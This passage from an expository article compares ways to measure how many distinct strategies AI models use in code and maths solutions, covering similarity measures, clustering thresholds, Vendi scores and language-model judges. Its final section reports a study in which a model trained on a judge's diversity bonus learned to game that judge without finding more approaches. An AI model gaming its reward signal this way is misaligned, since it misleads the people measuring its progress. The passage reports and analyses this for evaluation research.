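The classifier then showed that the wording of a request strongly affects which algorithms appear. On the tree task, the share of recursive programs was 0% when the prompt asked for low memory use and 89% when it asked for readability. Even irrelevant details had an effect. The share of Fibonacci programs that used the memory-saving version was 35% with no extra context, but between 68% and 84% when the prompt included details such as a team name or project code. Narula and colleagues estimate the standard error from labelling mistakes at about 6 percentage points, far too small to explain this change. A model tested with a project code in the prompt could therefore appear to miss algorithms that it would have used without one.

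Plagiarism detectors can compare programs without patterns written for each task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) uses JPlag, a program built to catch students who copy code. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of symbols that represent its instructions and looks for matching stretches, so changing variable names, comments or layout makes little difference. The diversity of a set of programs is then one minus the average similarity between pairs.

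Le Bronnec and colleagues take their examples from an exercise to find the largest number in a list that also contains other items. Two programs that differ mainly in variable names have a JPlag similarity of 1.00, although their word overlap is only 0.45. In another pair, one program loops through the list and keeps the largest number so far, while the other first collects the numbers in a new list. This pair has a higher word overlap, 0.56, but a lower JPlag similarity, 0.68. Word overlap therefore wrongly rates the second pair as more similar than the first, and JPlag corrects this. The scores don't establish whether the second pair contains two strategies, since Le Bronnec and colleagues claim only to measure repeated implementations.

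Across 2,745 combinations of model and problem, training that rewarded only correct programs reduced JPlag diversity in 57.2% of cases. Adding a reward for JPlag diversity increased it in 77.4% of cases, and the models also solved more problems. On a set of basic Python exercises, one model's success rate with a single attempt rose from 79.1% to 90.0%, and its JPlag diversity rose from 0.305 to 0.927.

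At 0.927, two programs for the same exercise have almost no structure in common. Basic exercises rarely have enough different algorithms to explain this, so much of the increase probably comes from writing the same algorithm in different ways. The researchers report that the improvement did not depend on superficial variation, and the higher success rates show that the variety was useful. But they did not count algorithms, and the mathematics results are a reason not to assume that the number of algorithms grew.

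### Comparing what programs do

Comparing the structure of two programs can miss a difference in strategy, even when the comparison ignores names and layout. Changing one word in a route-planning program, from "argmin" to "argmax", makes it choose the farthest town instead of the nearest. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, found that the syntax trees of two such programs had a similarity of 1. Their measure, BehaveSim, runs both programs from the same starting point and records the partial solutions each one produces, such as the route so far or the half-sorted list.

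This is close to the state-sequence distance for plans, except in how it pairs the states. Instead of comparing them step by step, BehaveSim uses *dynamic time warping*, which moves through both sequences in order but can match one state with several in a row, and chooses the matching with the smallest total difference. If d(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the difference between two partial solutions, the similarity is

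1 − (smallest total of d(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all matchings) / (length of the shorter sequence)

BehaveSim averages this over many problems and starting points.

The key puzzle shows why the pairing matters. If someone carries out the magnet plan but pauses for one step after taking the string, every later state arrives one step late. The first version of the state-sequence distance then puts the paused plan 0.38 from the original, the same distance as between the magnet and hook plans. Time warping matches the string-in-hand state twice and reduces the distance to 0, while the magnet and hook plans remain 0.38 apart. However, because the formula divides by the shorter length, sequences of unequal length can have a similarity below 0. For the magnet and screwdriver plans, it would be −0.22.

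Zhang and Lu tested BehaveSim and 12 other measures on hand-picked pairs of programs. The table gives the average similarity for three kinds of pair under some of these measures.

| Measure | Similar code, different behaviour | Different code, same behaviour | Different code, different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Syntax tree | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
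| Embedding (Jina) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Final results only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Record of all variables, compared by embedding (Jina) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| BehaveSim | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Only BehaveSim rated programs with the same behaviour as more similar than programs with similar code. Recording every variable did not help, which Zhang and Lu attribute to the many irrelevant changes in such a record. Among the measures compared with BehaveSim, shared word sequences separated the last two columns best, by 0.26, and the Jina embedding by only 0.06. Embeddings also did worst on the mathematics pairs.

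The test favours BehaveSim, because Zhang and Lu sorted the pairs by behaviour. It used only 30 pairs, and in three of them the two programs gave different results, so they could not both be correct solutions to one problem. Jangra and Muresan (2026) also question some of the pairs in the first column in *DivAlgo*. One pair consists of two programs that multiply matrices with their loops in a different order. Their partial results differ, but many programmers would call them the same algorithm.

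How often a program records its state also affects the comparison. Bubble sort repeatedly passes through a list swapping neighbours that are out of order, while insertion sort moves one number at a time into place, in this example also by swapping neighbours. If both start from 3, 2, 1 and record the list after every swap, they produce the same sequence: 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. If they record it only after each pass or insertion, bubble sort goes through 2, 1, 3 and insertion sort through 2, 3, 1 before reaching the sorted list. Averaging over many lists reduces the problem, because the two usually differ on longer lists even when recorded after every swap.

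Comparing execution states fails when there is no series of partial solutions to compare. Zhang and Lu limit their measure to algorithms that improve or extend a solution step by step. A program for the cube towers that uses the nine-cube formula produces 1,260 at once. A program that adds up the three cases passes through 280 and 700 on the way to 1,260, or through 560 and 980 if it takes the cases in reverse. The measure would find a difference between these two versions of the same method, and it would have only one number to represent the formula. Jangra and Muresan had the same difficulty with programming contest problems. For one problem, one solution simulates the process on a simple array, while another builds a table of jumps whose lengths are powers of two. The array and the table don't hold partial versions of the same thing, so lining them up has no clear meaning.

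### Classifying pairs as the same or different

A classifier can judge whether two programs use the same algorithm without relying on hand-written patterns or recorded states. Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama-3.1-8B as the classifier in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* and grouped programs by its judgments. This group is different from the one that studied mathematics. According to Jangra and Muresan, Lee, Chon and colleagues found more variety when a model sampled its answers more randomly and when they combined programs from different models.

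Comparing solutions in pairs works for any problem, even if its solutions don't pass through comparable states. But it takes many comparisons, since 50 programs form 1,225 pairs. The results also may not be transitive, so A could match B and B could match C without A matching C. Sorting solutions into a fixed list of families avoids this second problem.

The accuracy of such a classifier is also hard to establish. Jangra and Muresan report that human agreement in the study by Lee, Chon and colleagues fell as the text of the programs differed more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.58 for programs between 100 and 500 edits apart and 0.25 for those at least 500 edits apart. The C++ programs that Jangra and Muresan took from contests averaged more than 1,800 edits apart.

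They therefore used the majority verdict of six language models as their standard for 700 pairs, and measured how often each method gave a random "different" pair a lower similarity than a random "same" pair. Guessing would be right half the time. Comparing the dependencies between instructions was right 57.7% of the time. An embedding model for code was right 68.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well. After extra training on pairs labelled by other language models, the embedding model reached 72.7%. It still got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong, and the standard itself rests on the six models' classifications of which algorithms are different.

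## Turning distances into groups

The magnet and hook plans are 0.57 apart by their actions. To decide whether they are one strategy or two, someone also has to choose a *threshold*, the largest distance at which two solutions still count as the same strategy. Grouping more than two solutions also requires a rule for joining them. A guide from WE1S (2019), a text-analysis project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists the distance, the joining rule and when to stop joining as the three main challenges of this kind of grouping.

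### When "close enough" does not carry over

Suppose plan A consists of actions 1, 2 and 3, plan B of actions 2, 3 and 4, and plan C of actions 3, 4 and 5. A and B share two of four actions, so their action-set distance is 0.5, and so is the distance between B and C. A and C share only one of five actions, so their distance is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, A and B count as the same strategy, and so do B and C, but A and C do not. No division into groups is consistent with all three results, so the joining rule has to contradict at least one of them.

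Programs usually build the groups from the bottom up:

1. Put every solution in a group of its own.
2. Measure the distance between every two groups.
3. Merge the two closest groups if their distance is at or below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no two groups are close enough.

The joining rule defines the distance in step 2. *Single linkage* uses the distance between the two closest members, one from each group. *Complete linkage* uses the distance between the two farthest members, one from each group, and *average linkage* uses the mean distance over all such pairs. In the example, the program first merges A and B, and the rules then give different results for C.

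| Rule | Distance from the group A, B to C | Groups at 0.6 | Groups at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average linkage | 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| Complete linkage | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

Stanford NLP Group's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* explains the difference between single and complete linkage using a network in which a line connects any two items that are similar enough. Single linkage puts two items in the same group if any path of lines joins them, while complete linkage requires a direct line between every pair in the group. Single linkage can therefore produce long groups whose ends have little in common, an effect called chaining. Li and colleagues' idea of counting unconnected groups of solutions amounts to single linkage, so chaining can occur even when experts have judged every pair.

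Because of chaining, an extra answer can make a system look less versatile. At a threshold of 0.3, the six plans for retrieving the key form six groups when compared by their actions. A seventh plan, which puts both the magnet and the hook on the string, is 0.29 from both the magnet plan and the hook plan. Single linkage therefore joins all three, and the number of strategies falls from six to five.

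Complete linkage prevents such chains but is sensitive to outliers. Suppose four solutions lie on a line at positions 4, 5.2, 6 and 6.9, and the threshold is 3. They form one group, since the two ends are 2.9 apart. Adding a fifth solution at 1.2 splits that group. The solution at 4 is 2.8 from the new solution and 2.9 from the farthest of the other three, so complete linkage groups it with the new one.

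Ties can also make the groups depend on the order of the input. A and B are exactly as far apart as B and C, so complete linkage could merge either pair first, and many programs merge whichever comes first. If A and C are strategies on a reference list and B is a system's solution, the order of the file then determines which of the two strategies the system is counted as missing. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method that always merges groups two at a time can avoid such dependence on labels or order. A program can avoid it by merging all tied groups at once.

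### The six plans grouped

The next table shows the six plans grouped at two thresholds. The joining rule doesn't change the groups, because the three string plans are all equally far from one another and the three general methods are nearly 1 apart.

| Distance | Groups at 0.6 | Groups at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Action-set | 4: magnet, hook and tape; screwdriver; coin; vacuum cleaner | 3: magnet, hook and tape; screwdriver and coin; vacuum cleaner |
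| Causal-link | 6: each plan alone | 5: magnet; hook; tape; screwdriver and coin; vacuum cleaner |
| State-sequence | 4: magnet, hook and tape; screwdriver; coin; vacuum cleaner | 3: magnet, hook and tape; screwdriver and coin; vacuum cleaner |

How strict a threshold of 0.6 is therefore depends on the distance. It joins the string plans under two of the distances and nothing under the third. The results for actions and states match only because 0.6 is above both 0.57 and 0.38. A threshold of 0.5 would give six groups by actions and four by states. At 0.8, all three distances would give the same three groups.

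The five groups under the causal-link distance suit none of the purposes discussed so far. A coin and a screwdriver count as the same strategy while a magnet and a hook count as different ones, only because of a detail in how the task description defines fixing a tool to the string. An evaluator who saw only the number of groups would have no reason to suspect this problem.

### Choosing the threshold

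One way to choose a threshold is to have people label some pairs of solutions as the same or different, and then find the value that best reproduces their labels. A common measure of success combines two shares. Precision P is the share of the pairs joined by the program that people also call the same, and recall R is the share of the pairs people call the same that the program joins. Their combination is

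F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This measure can hide the loss of a rare strategy. Suppose seven solutions use the magnet and one uses the vacuum cleaner. They form 28 pairs, and in 21 of them both solutions use the same strategy. A threshold high enough to put all eight solutions in one group has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.86, even though the vacuum cleaner is no longer counted as a separate strategy. The labels also come from particular problems. Lee and colleagues found that the amount of text shared by all solutions varies by problem, so a threshold that separates strategies on one problem may merge them on another.

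Labeling takes time, so evaluators may instead vary the threshold a little, or draw a new sample of solutions, and keep a grouping that stays the same. But some useless groupings are very stable. The six plans, when compared by actions, remain six groups at every threshold below 0.57, which shows only that no two of them are nearly identical. A high enough threshold always gives a single group. If two systems write in very different styles, a stable grouping may also separate solutions by system rather than by strategy.

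Evaluators can also list the distances at which groups merge and stop merging before the largest jump. Stanford NLP Group's *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering* describes the tree diagram, or dendrogram, that records these merges. When compared by their actions, the plans merge at 0.57, 0.57, 0.67, 1 and 1. The largest jump comes after 0.67, and stopping there leaves three groups. The causal-link and state-sequence distances also give three groups, so this rule removes the disagreement in the table.

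This rule still leaves some choices to the evaluator. For states, the merges at 0.38, 0.64 and 0.96 give three groups if the evaluator subtracts neighbouring values, but four if the evaluator divides them, because 0.64 is 1.7 times 0.38 and 0.96 is 1.5 times 0.64. The rule can also split one strategy into several, because there is a largest jump even when every solution uses the magnet and only the wording varies. And however clear the gap, three groups don't help a shopkeeper who needs to know that a hook can replace a magnet.

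### What Kleinberg's theorem rules out

These difficulties raise the question of whether a better formula could derive the groups from the distances alone. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have all three of the following properties:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- *Richness*: for every possible division into groups, some set of distances produces it.
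- *Consistency*: if distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between the groups grow or stay the same, the groups do not change.

Any two of these are possible together. With single linkage, it is the rule for stopping that determines which one is lost.

| Stop merging at | Property lost |
|---|---|
| a fixed distance, such as 0.6 | scale invariance |
| a fixed number of groups | richness |
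| a fixed share of the largest distance | consistency |

The last row is the least obvious. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 times the largest distance. When plans are compared by their actions, the largest distance is 1, so the threshold is 0.6 and the plans form four groups, with the screwdriver and coin plans in separate groups. Now suppose the distance measure has no upper limit, and the vacuum plan moves away until it is 1.2 from every other plan. The threshold rises to 0.72, so the screwdriver and coin plans, still 0.67 apart, merge into one group. There are now fewer groups, even though the only change was to move the groups farther apart.

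The theorem assumes that the method receives only the distances, returns a single division into groups and works for any distances. People who count strategies can also label pairs, and they know what the count is for. If they always use the same distance, they lose little by giving up scale invariance. An action-set distance has a fixed meaning, so nobody needs the groups to stay the same when all the distances double. But if they switch to another distance or embedding model, the old threshold no longer has a clear meaning.

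Consistency can also rule out a better grouping. Suppose the three string plans form one group, and the magnet and hook plans then become almost identical while the tape plan stays as different from them as before. Two groups might now describe the plans better, but consistency requires keeping the one group. Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) make this criticism in *Measures of Clustering Quality* and conclude that the impossibility comes largely from Kleinberg's formalism. They propose grading possible groupings instead of producing a single one. Their version of consistency requires only that the original grouping's grade does not fall, so another grouping may now get a higher grade. All three properties are then compatible.

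One of their grades, which suits chain-like groups, divides the length of the weakest link needed to connect two members of the same group by the shortest distance between groups. Lower values are better. When distance is measured by actions, dividing the key plans into three groups scores 0.67/1 = 0.67, better than the 0.57/0.67 = 0.86 for four groups. When it is measured by states, four groups score better, with 0.59 against 0.67. A grade that satisfies all the properties can therefore still give a different number of strategies for each distance.

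Kuroda and colleagues avoid the impossibility by requiring a method to return a whole tree of groups within groups. They show that suitable versions of the three properties can then hold together. A form of single linkage that merges tied groups in one step satisfies these versions, but the corresponding forms of complete and average linkage do not. Infinitely many methods satisfy them and can disagree, but any finite number of these methods share some groups that are far enough from everything else.

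For the key puzzle, a tree can record that the magnet and the hook are different tools and also versions of one method. It therefore describes the solutions better than any single row of the grouping table. But a missed-alternative rate needs a denominator, so someone still has to decide where to cut the tree.

### Counting without groups

Some measures soften the count instead. If a system's solutions fall into groups with shares p₁, p₂, and so on, their *entropy* is

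H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and e raised to the power H is the effective number of groups. Five magnet solutions and one vacuum solution have shares of 5/6 and 1/6, which gives 1.57. Three of each give exactly 2.

Entropy in this form still requires groups. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) removes that requirement. It starts from a table of similarities between each pair of n solutions, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. It divides the table by n and uses the eigenvalues of the result in place of the shares. For two solutions with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The magnet and hook plans have an action similarity of 3/7, so the eigenvalues are 5/7 and 2/7, and the score is 1.82. All six plans together score 5.41 by actions and 5.72 by causal links. At a threshold of 0.6, the two distances gave four and six groups, so the score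 is much less sensitive than the number of groups to the choice of distance.

The Vendi score also keeps rising clearly with each further approach, unlike the average distance between pairs. With a perfect similarity measure, four solutions spread as evenly as possible over one, two, three and four approaches have scores of 1, 2, 2.83 and 4. But the user has to supply the similarity measure. If wording affects that measure, it also affects the score, and no eigenvalue calculation can correct that.

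Neither measure shows what a system missed. A system that offers the magnet and the screwdriver scores 2 by actions, and so does one that offers the magnet and the vacuum cleaner, but the first missed suction and the second missed opening the grate. Friedman and Dieng present it as an advantage that their score needs no reference data, and for many purposes it is, but not for identifying what a system missed.

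The score can even rank two systems in the wrong order for this purpose. Suppose 14 of one system's 16 solutions use a string, one opens the grate and one uses suction. The system has found all three general methods, but its effective number is only 1.59. Another system that uses a string eight times and opens the grate eight times scores 2, although it never uses suction. Friedman and Dieng similarly found that some image generators produced every labelled category in a dataset but were less diverse than the dataset itself.

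*VendiRL* (2025), which applies the score to skills that a program learns by trial and error, notes that some interpretations of diversity in ecology emphasise abundance and others emphasise balance. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes this emphasis adjustable through a setting called the order q. Low orders give more weight to rare items, and the paper recommends values from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity. At 0.1, the system with 14 string solutions scores 2.77 and the other still scores 2, so the ranking is right again. At infinite order, which the paper recommends for detecting duplicates, the first system scores only 1.14. Even at the best setting, the score is only a number and does not name the strategies.

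### A study that controls the number of solutions

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these steps to evaluate a training method called VEPO. VEPO adds a bonus to GRPO, the standard training that rewards only correct answers. The bonus raises the probability of correct solutions that the model rarely writes. Fu and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter model with each method and asked whether the VEPO model used more strategies.

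A model can show more strategies just by being right more often, so Fu and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct solutions from each model. They gave both models 32 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH500 and kept the 441 problems that both had solved at least eight times. For each problem, they then drew eight correct solutions per model and averaged the results over 10,000 draws.

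The researchers removed the final answers, pooled both models' solutions, converted each solution into a vector with an embedding model, and grouped the vectors using average linkage. They defined a strategy as a shared mathematical plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution, regardless of wording or notation. Two university mathematicians labelled 600 pairs of solutions without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before comparing the models, the researchers used F1 on development pairs to choose one threshold for all problems. On separate pairs, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.84.

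| Measure per problem | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number of groups | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share of solutions in the largest group | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The gain of 0.37 groups (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50) is about one extra group for every three problems. It fell only to 0.31 when the researchers used a different embedding model, chosen in advance, and to 0.34 when they compared solutions of matching length. The length check matters because VEPO's bonus depends on the probability of the whole text, which falls with every added word. Longer solutions therefore get a larger bonus, and their embeddings might differ whatever strategy they use.

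The matched samples rule out accuracy as the explanation, and the length check makes length unlikely, but wording could still be the explanation. VEPO treats every different text as a different solution, so it rewards a rare phrasing of a common method as well as a rare method. Embeddings also depend on phrasing, and a second embedding model may have the same errors as the first. A recall of 0.84 presumably means that the program separated about one in six of the pairs that people called the same. Such errors would inflate the counts for both models, and would also inflate the difference if VEPO's model varies its phrasing more. Separate precision and recall figures for each model would help settle this, but Fu and colleagues give only a single figure for each measure.

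The confidence interval also covers only variation between problems. Fu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, but they report accuracy for the repeats, not the number of groups. The result applies to problems that both models often solve, which are probably the easier ones. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are a working substitute for strategies and don't show how much of the range of possible solutions either model covers.

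Fu and colleagues pooled the solutions before grouping them, so they could have identified the groups that only one model reached. They report the counts but not the members of the groups, so the strategies that each model missed remain unknown. An average gain of 0.37 is compatible with VEPO's model finding new strategies on some problems and losing old ones on others.

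## Grouping with language-model judges and checking them against people

Researchers can ask a language model to group the solutions by a written criterion, so they don't have to choose a distance and a threshold. The granularity of the groups then depends on how this *language-model judge* interprets the criterion. Evaluators have to compare its groups with people's to find out how finely it separates strategies.

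### Judging a whole set at once

A judge that receives the whole set has to put every solution in exactly one group, so it can't give contradictory answers, as it can when comparing pairs. It also needs far fewer requests. A set of 64 solutions contains 2,016 pairs, but the procedure Lee and colleagues used in their study of mathematical solutions takes about nine requests.

Their judge, GPT-5.2, groups the solutions in batches of at most eight. The researchers then give it one representative from each group to sort in a final request, and every other solution goes into the same final group as its representative. For each group, the judge has to write a name, briefly explain the core idea and list the solutions by number. It then has to compare every pair of groups and merge those that differ only in how the solver carried out the method. Grouping up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems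 cost about $7.

When solutions are judged in batches, wrongly splitting a strategy is easier to repair than wrongly merging two. If the judge splits the magnet solutions in one batch into two groups, the final request can reunite them. If it merges a hook solution with several magnet solutions, the representative will probably be a magnet, and no later step separates the hook. A strategy that appears in only one batch can disappear this way. The other solutions in a batch may also affect how the judge groups a pair, since a magnet and a hook look more alike beside a vacuum cleaner than beside a second magnet.

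Some judges rate or compare the variety in whole sets of solutions instead of sorting them into groups. In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), GPT-5.4 reads 32 solutions and gives the set three scores out of ten, which are averaged. One score is for differences in "reasoning flow or step order", so taking the magnet before the string could count as variety. The judge in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) compares two sets of answers and decides which contains more distinct approaches, or declares a tie if the difference is superficial or unclear. Either method can be used to compare two systems, but neither produces a list of strategies that can be checked for missing entries.

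Groups are also easier to reuse than scores. In *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026), a judge groups all of a model's attempts at a problem. The training method then forms many smaller sets from these attempts and scores each set by multiplying its average reward by its diversity. Eight attempts, for example, contain 70 different sets of four, and one grouping is enough to score them all.

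### Three stages and a reward

The judge in *Rewarding the Rare* also works during training. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a larger model from the same family groups them. The procedure has three stages:

1. The judge reads all eight attempts, states its criteria and explains in prose which attempts belong together.
2. Another language model extracts the groups from this explanation. With five attempts, the result might be group 1 with attempts 1 and 5, group 2 with attempts 3 and 4, and group 3 with attempt 2.
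3. A further request turns the groups into a list with one number per attempt, here 1, 3, 2, 2, 1.

The last two stages only change the format, so they can't correct a bad grouping. They let the judge explain its reasoning freely while still giving the training program a list it can use.

The program then calculates how strongly each attempt should influence the model. It gives a correct attempt a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, subtracts the average reward for the problem, and divides by the standard deviation. It multiplies the result by the weight 1/fᵅ, where f is the size of the attempt's group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the key puzzle, six of them correct, and α is 1.

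| Attempts | Result | Signal before weighting | Signal after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a magnet | correct | 0.58 each | 0.12 each |
| One with a vacuum cleaner | correct | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Two with a hook | wrong | −1.73 each | −0.87 each |

The single vacuum attempt now has as much influence as the five magnet attempts together. The weight also applies to failures, so a failed attempt that is alone in its group keeps its full penalty, while failures in a large group are penalised less. The method therefore favours a rare strategy only when it works. By contrast, the method of Orney and colleagues can give a wrong attempt a positive signal if it adds enough variety to the sets it belongs to.

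The weights are only as reliable as the judge's groups. *Rewarding the Rare* acknowledges that wrong groupings may distort the signal, and its main text does not report how often the judge agrees with people.

The researchers did check the trained model by hand. They took 20 hard problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and compiled a list of methods for each from human solutions. They then sampled 32 attempts per problem from a Qwen2.5 model before and after training, and matched the correct attempts to the lists. The model used the same number of listed methods before and after training on 16 problems, and more after training on the other four. On one geometry problem, the number rose from two of five methods to all five. On the problem where the trained model missed dynamic programming, it rose from one of four methods to three.

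People did the matching, so the result doesn't depend on the judge used in training, but it is weak evidence for the reward. If neither model were better, all four differences would still favor the same model one time in eight. The comparison is also with the model before training, not with a model trained on ordinary rewards, so the weighting may not be the cause. Part of the higher coverage may reflect accuracy, because training also improved the model's success over repeated attempts. The trained model also beat a model trained on ordinary rewards on this measure. Training another model with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of that advantage came from the judge's decisions.

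### How often the judge matched people

Lee and colleagues tested their judge on the 80 human-labelled pairs they had used to test distance measures. They had developed its instructions on separate examples, so these pairs were a fair test. The judge matched the human labels on 85.0% of the pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80.0%. Of the 64 pairs on which the annotators agreed, the judge labelled only two differently.

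The 85.0% and the 80.0% are not directly comparable, because the researchers settled the labels of the 16 disputed pairs. It is fairer to compare the judge with one annotator chosen at random. They would agree on 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs and, on average, half of the disputed ones, since the judge's label always matches one of the two annotators' labels. That is 70 of 80 pairs, or 87.5%, so the judge agreed with an annotator more often than the two annotators agreed with each other.

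The researchers repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The table gives the number of pairs on which each judge matched the final labels. The numbers for disputed pairs are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Clear pairs (of 64) | Disputed pairs (of 16) | All pairs (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 6 | 68 (85%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 11 | 68 (85%) |

The judges had the same overall score but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2 was more reliable on the clear pairs, but on the disputed ones it matched the researchers' decisions slightly less than half the time. Sixteen pairs are too few to show that it was worse than chance, but they suggest that a judge with a good overall score can still be unreliable on borderline cases, where granularity matters most. The 85% overall score is also imprecise. If the 80 pairs were independent, the margin of error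 would run from about 76% to 91%, but they came from only 20 problems and so may not be independent.

### What agreement figures can hide

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs that the judge and people label the same way. Some of this agreement is due to chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it with the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides used each label as often as they did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If about half of the 80 pairs have the same approach, pₑ is 0.5, so the judge's 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70 and the annotators' 80% to about 0.60.

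The *adjusted Rand index* compares two complete groupings of the same solutions. It sorts all the pairs into four counts:

- a, the pairs that both groupings join
- b, the pairs that only the people join
- c, the pairs that only the judge joins
- d, the pairs that neither joins.

The ordinary Rand index is (a + d)/(a + b + c + d), which is simply raw agreement over all pairs. The adjusted version is

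2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

*Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) lists this formula under both the adjusted Rand index and Cohen's kappa. The adjusted Rand index is therefore kappa calculated on every pair in the set, whereas tests like Lee and colleagues' use selected pairs.

Suppose a system gives twelve solutions to the key puzzle, two with each of the six tools. People put them into six groups of two, but the judge treats every solution as a separate strategy. Of the 66 possible pairs of solutions, people group six together and the judge groups none, so they agree on the other 60. Raw agreement is 91%, even though the judge counts twice as many strategies as people do. The adjusted Rand index is 0, because a judge that never grouped any solutions together would reach 91% without reading them.

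The ordinary index is high here because both sides place most pairs in different groups. According to *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015), it approaches its maximum as the number of groups grows. *Comparing high dimensional partitions, with the Coclustering Adjusted Rand Index* (2017) adds that even two random groupings tend to score close to 1.

The adjusted index reveals this error but, like F1, it can still be high when the judge misses a rare strategy. Suppose instead that ten of the twelve solutions use the magnet, one uses the screwdriver and one uses the vacuum cleaner. People form three groups, but the judge puts the screwdriver and vacuum cleaner solutions together.

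| Twelve solutions | Groups by people | Groups by judge | Raw agreement | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with each tool | 6 | 12 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Ten magnets, one screwdriver, one vacuum cleaner | 3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The judge missed one of the three strategies, yet the index is still high, at 0.96. Warrens and van der Hoef explain that overall indices are averages in which each group's weight depends on the number of pairs it contains, which grows roughly with the square of the group's size. The ten magnet solutions form 45 pairs, while a solution alone in its group forms none. Rare strategies, which a system is most likely to miss, therefore have almost no influence on the index. Evaluators also need to compare the number of groups and check that every group formed by people has a counterpart among the judge's.

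### Judges with different granularity

Lee and colleagues compared three judges by measuring the expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions from the untrained model Qwen2.5-3B. The number was 2.302 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 2.129 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.031 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model. The highest number is 13% above the lowest, although all three judged solutions from the same model.

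The gap between two judges' counts varies with the system being evaluated, so evaluators can't remove it with a fixed correction. GPT-5.2 and Claude counted almost the same number of approaches for the model trained with GRPO (1.786 and 1.791), but differed much more on the version trained with DIVER's text-diversity reward (1.519 and 1.756). Both judges found fewer approaches after training, but they ranked the trained models differently. The version rewarded for varied equations ranked first of four by GPT-5.2's count (1.884) and last by Claude's (1.712).

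Two judges given the same written criterion may still differ in how finely they group solutions, so when measuring a missed-alternative rate, the same judge should group both the reference list and the system's output.

### What happened when a judge set the reward

Since rewards for varied wording or equations had not preserved the variety of approaches, Lee and colleagues tried rewarding approaches directly. They used the Qwen judge, because a commercial model would have been too expensive to run throughout training. The judge grouped the correct solutions to each problem, and each solution in a group of size n received a bonus. The researchers tried three formulas:

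- 1/n, so that the bonuses in every group add up to 1 and the total equals the number of groups
- 1/√n, so that the total also rises when solutions are spread evenly. Six solutions earn 3.46 in two groups of three, but 3.24 in groups of five and one.
- √((1 + α)/(n + α)), with α = 2, a softer version of 1/√n that reduces the advantage of very small groups.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each bonus and counted the approaches with the Qwen judge and with GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training.

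| Training | Count by Qwen judge (used in training) | Count by GPT-5.2 (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Softer version | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

With the 1/√n bonus, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge used in training and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, the independent judge. GPT-5.2 had found more approaches than the Qwen judge in the untrained model's solutions, but it found fewer within the first few training steps. The same reversal appears in the final counts for the other two bonuses but not for GRPO, where the Qwen judge had no influence on the model.

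Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce solutions that this particular judge would separate, without using more approaches. The pattern supports this conclusion, but no people labelled the trained models' solutions. The annotators' pairs came from models without this kind of training, so GPT-5.2 could also be less accurate on the new solutions. The experiment covers only one model size. In repeated training runs with other methods, the counts typically varied by about 0.1, so the small differences between the three bonuses could be due to chance. But GPT-5.2's counts for all three bonuses are at least 0.29 below the count for GRPO, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

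Using the Qwen judge both to train and to measure would have led to the wrong conclusion about the softer bonus. The softer bonus produced more approaches than GRPO by that judge's count (1.786 against 1.702), but fewer by the independent count (1.499 against 1.786). A missed-alternative rate from the training judge could be too low in the same way, and only for the system trained on it, which would distort comparisons with other systems. A judge that has set a model's reward should therefore not be used to measure the result. A different judge from the same model family may not be independent enough either, since related models could share preferences.

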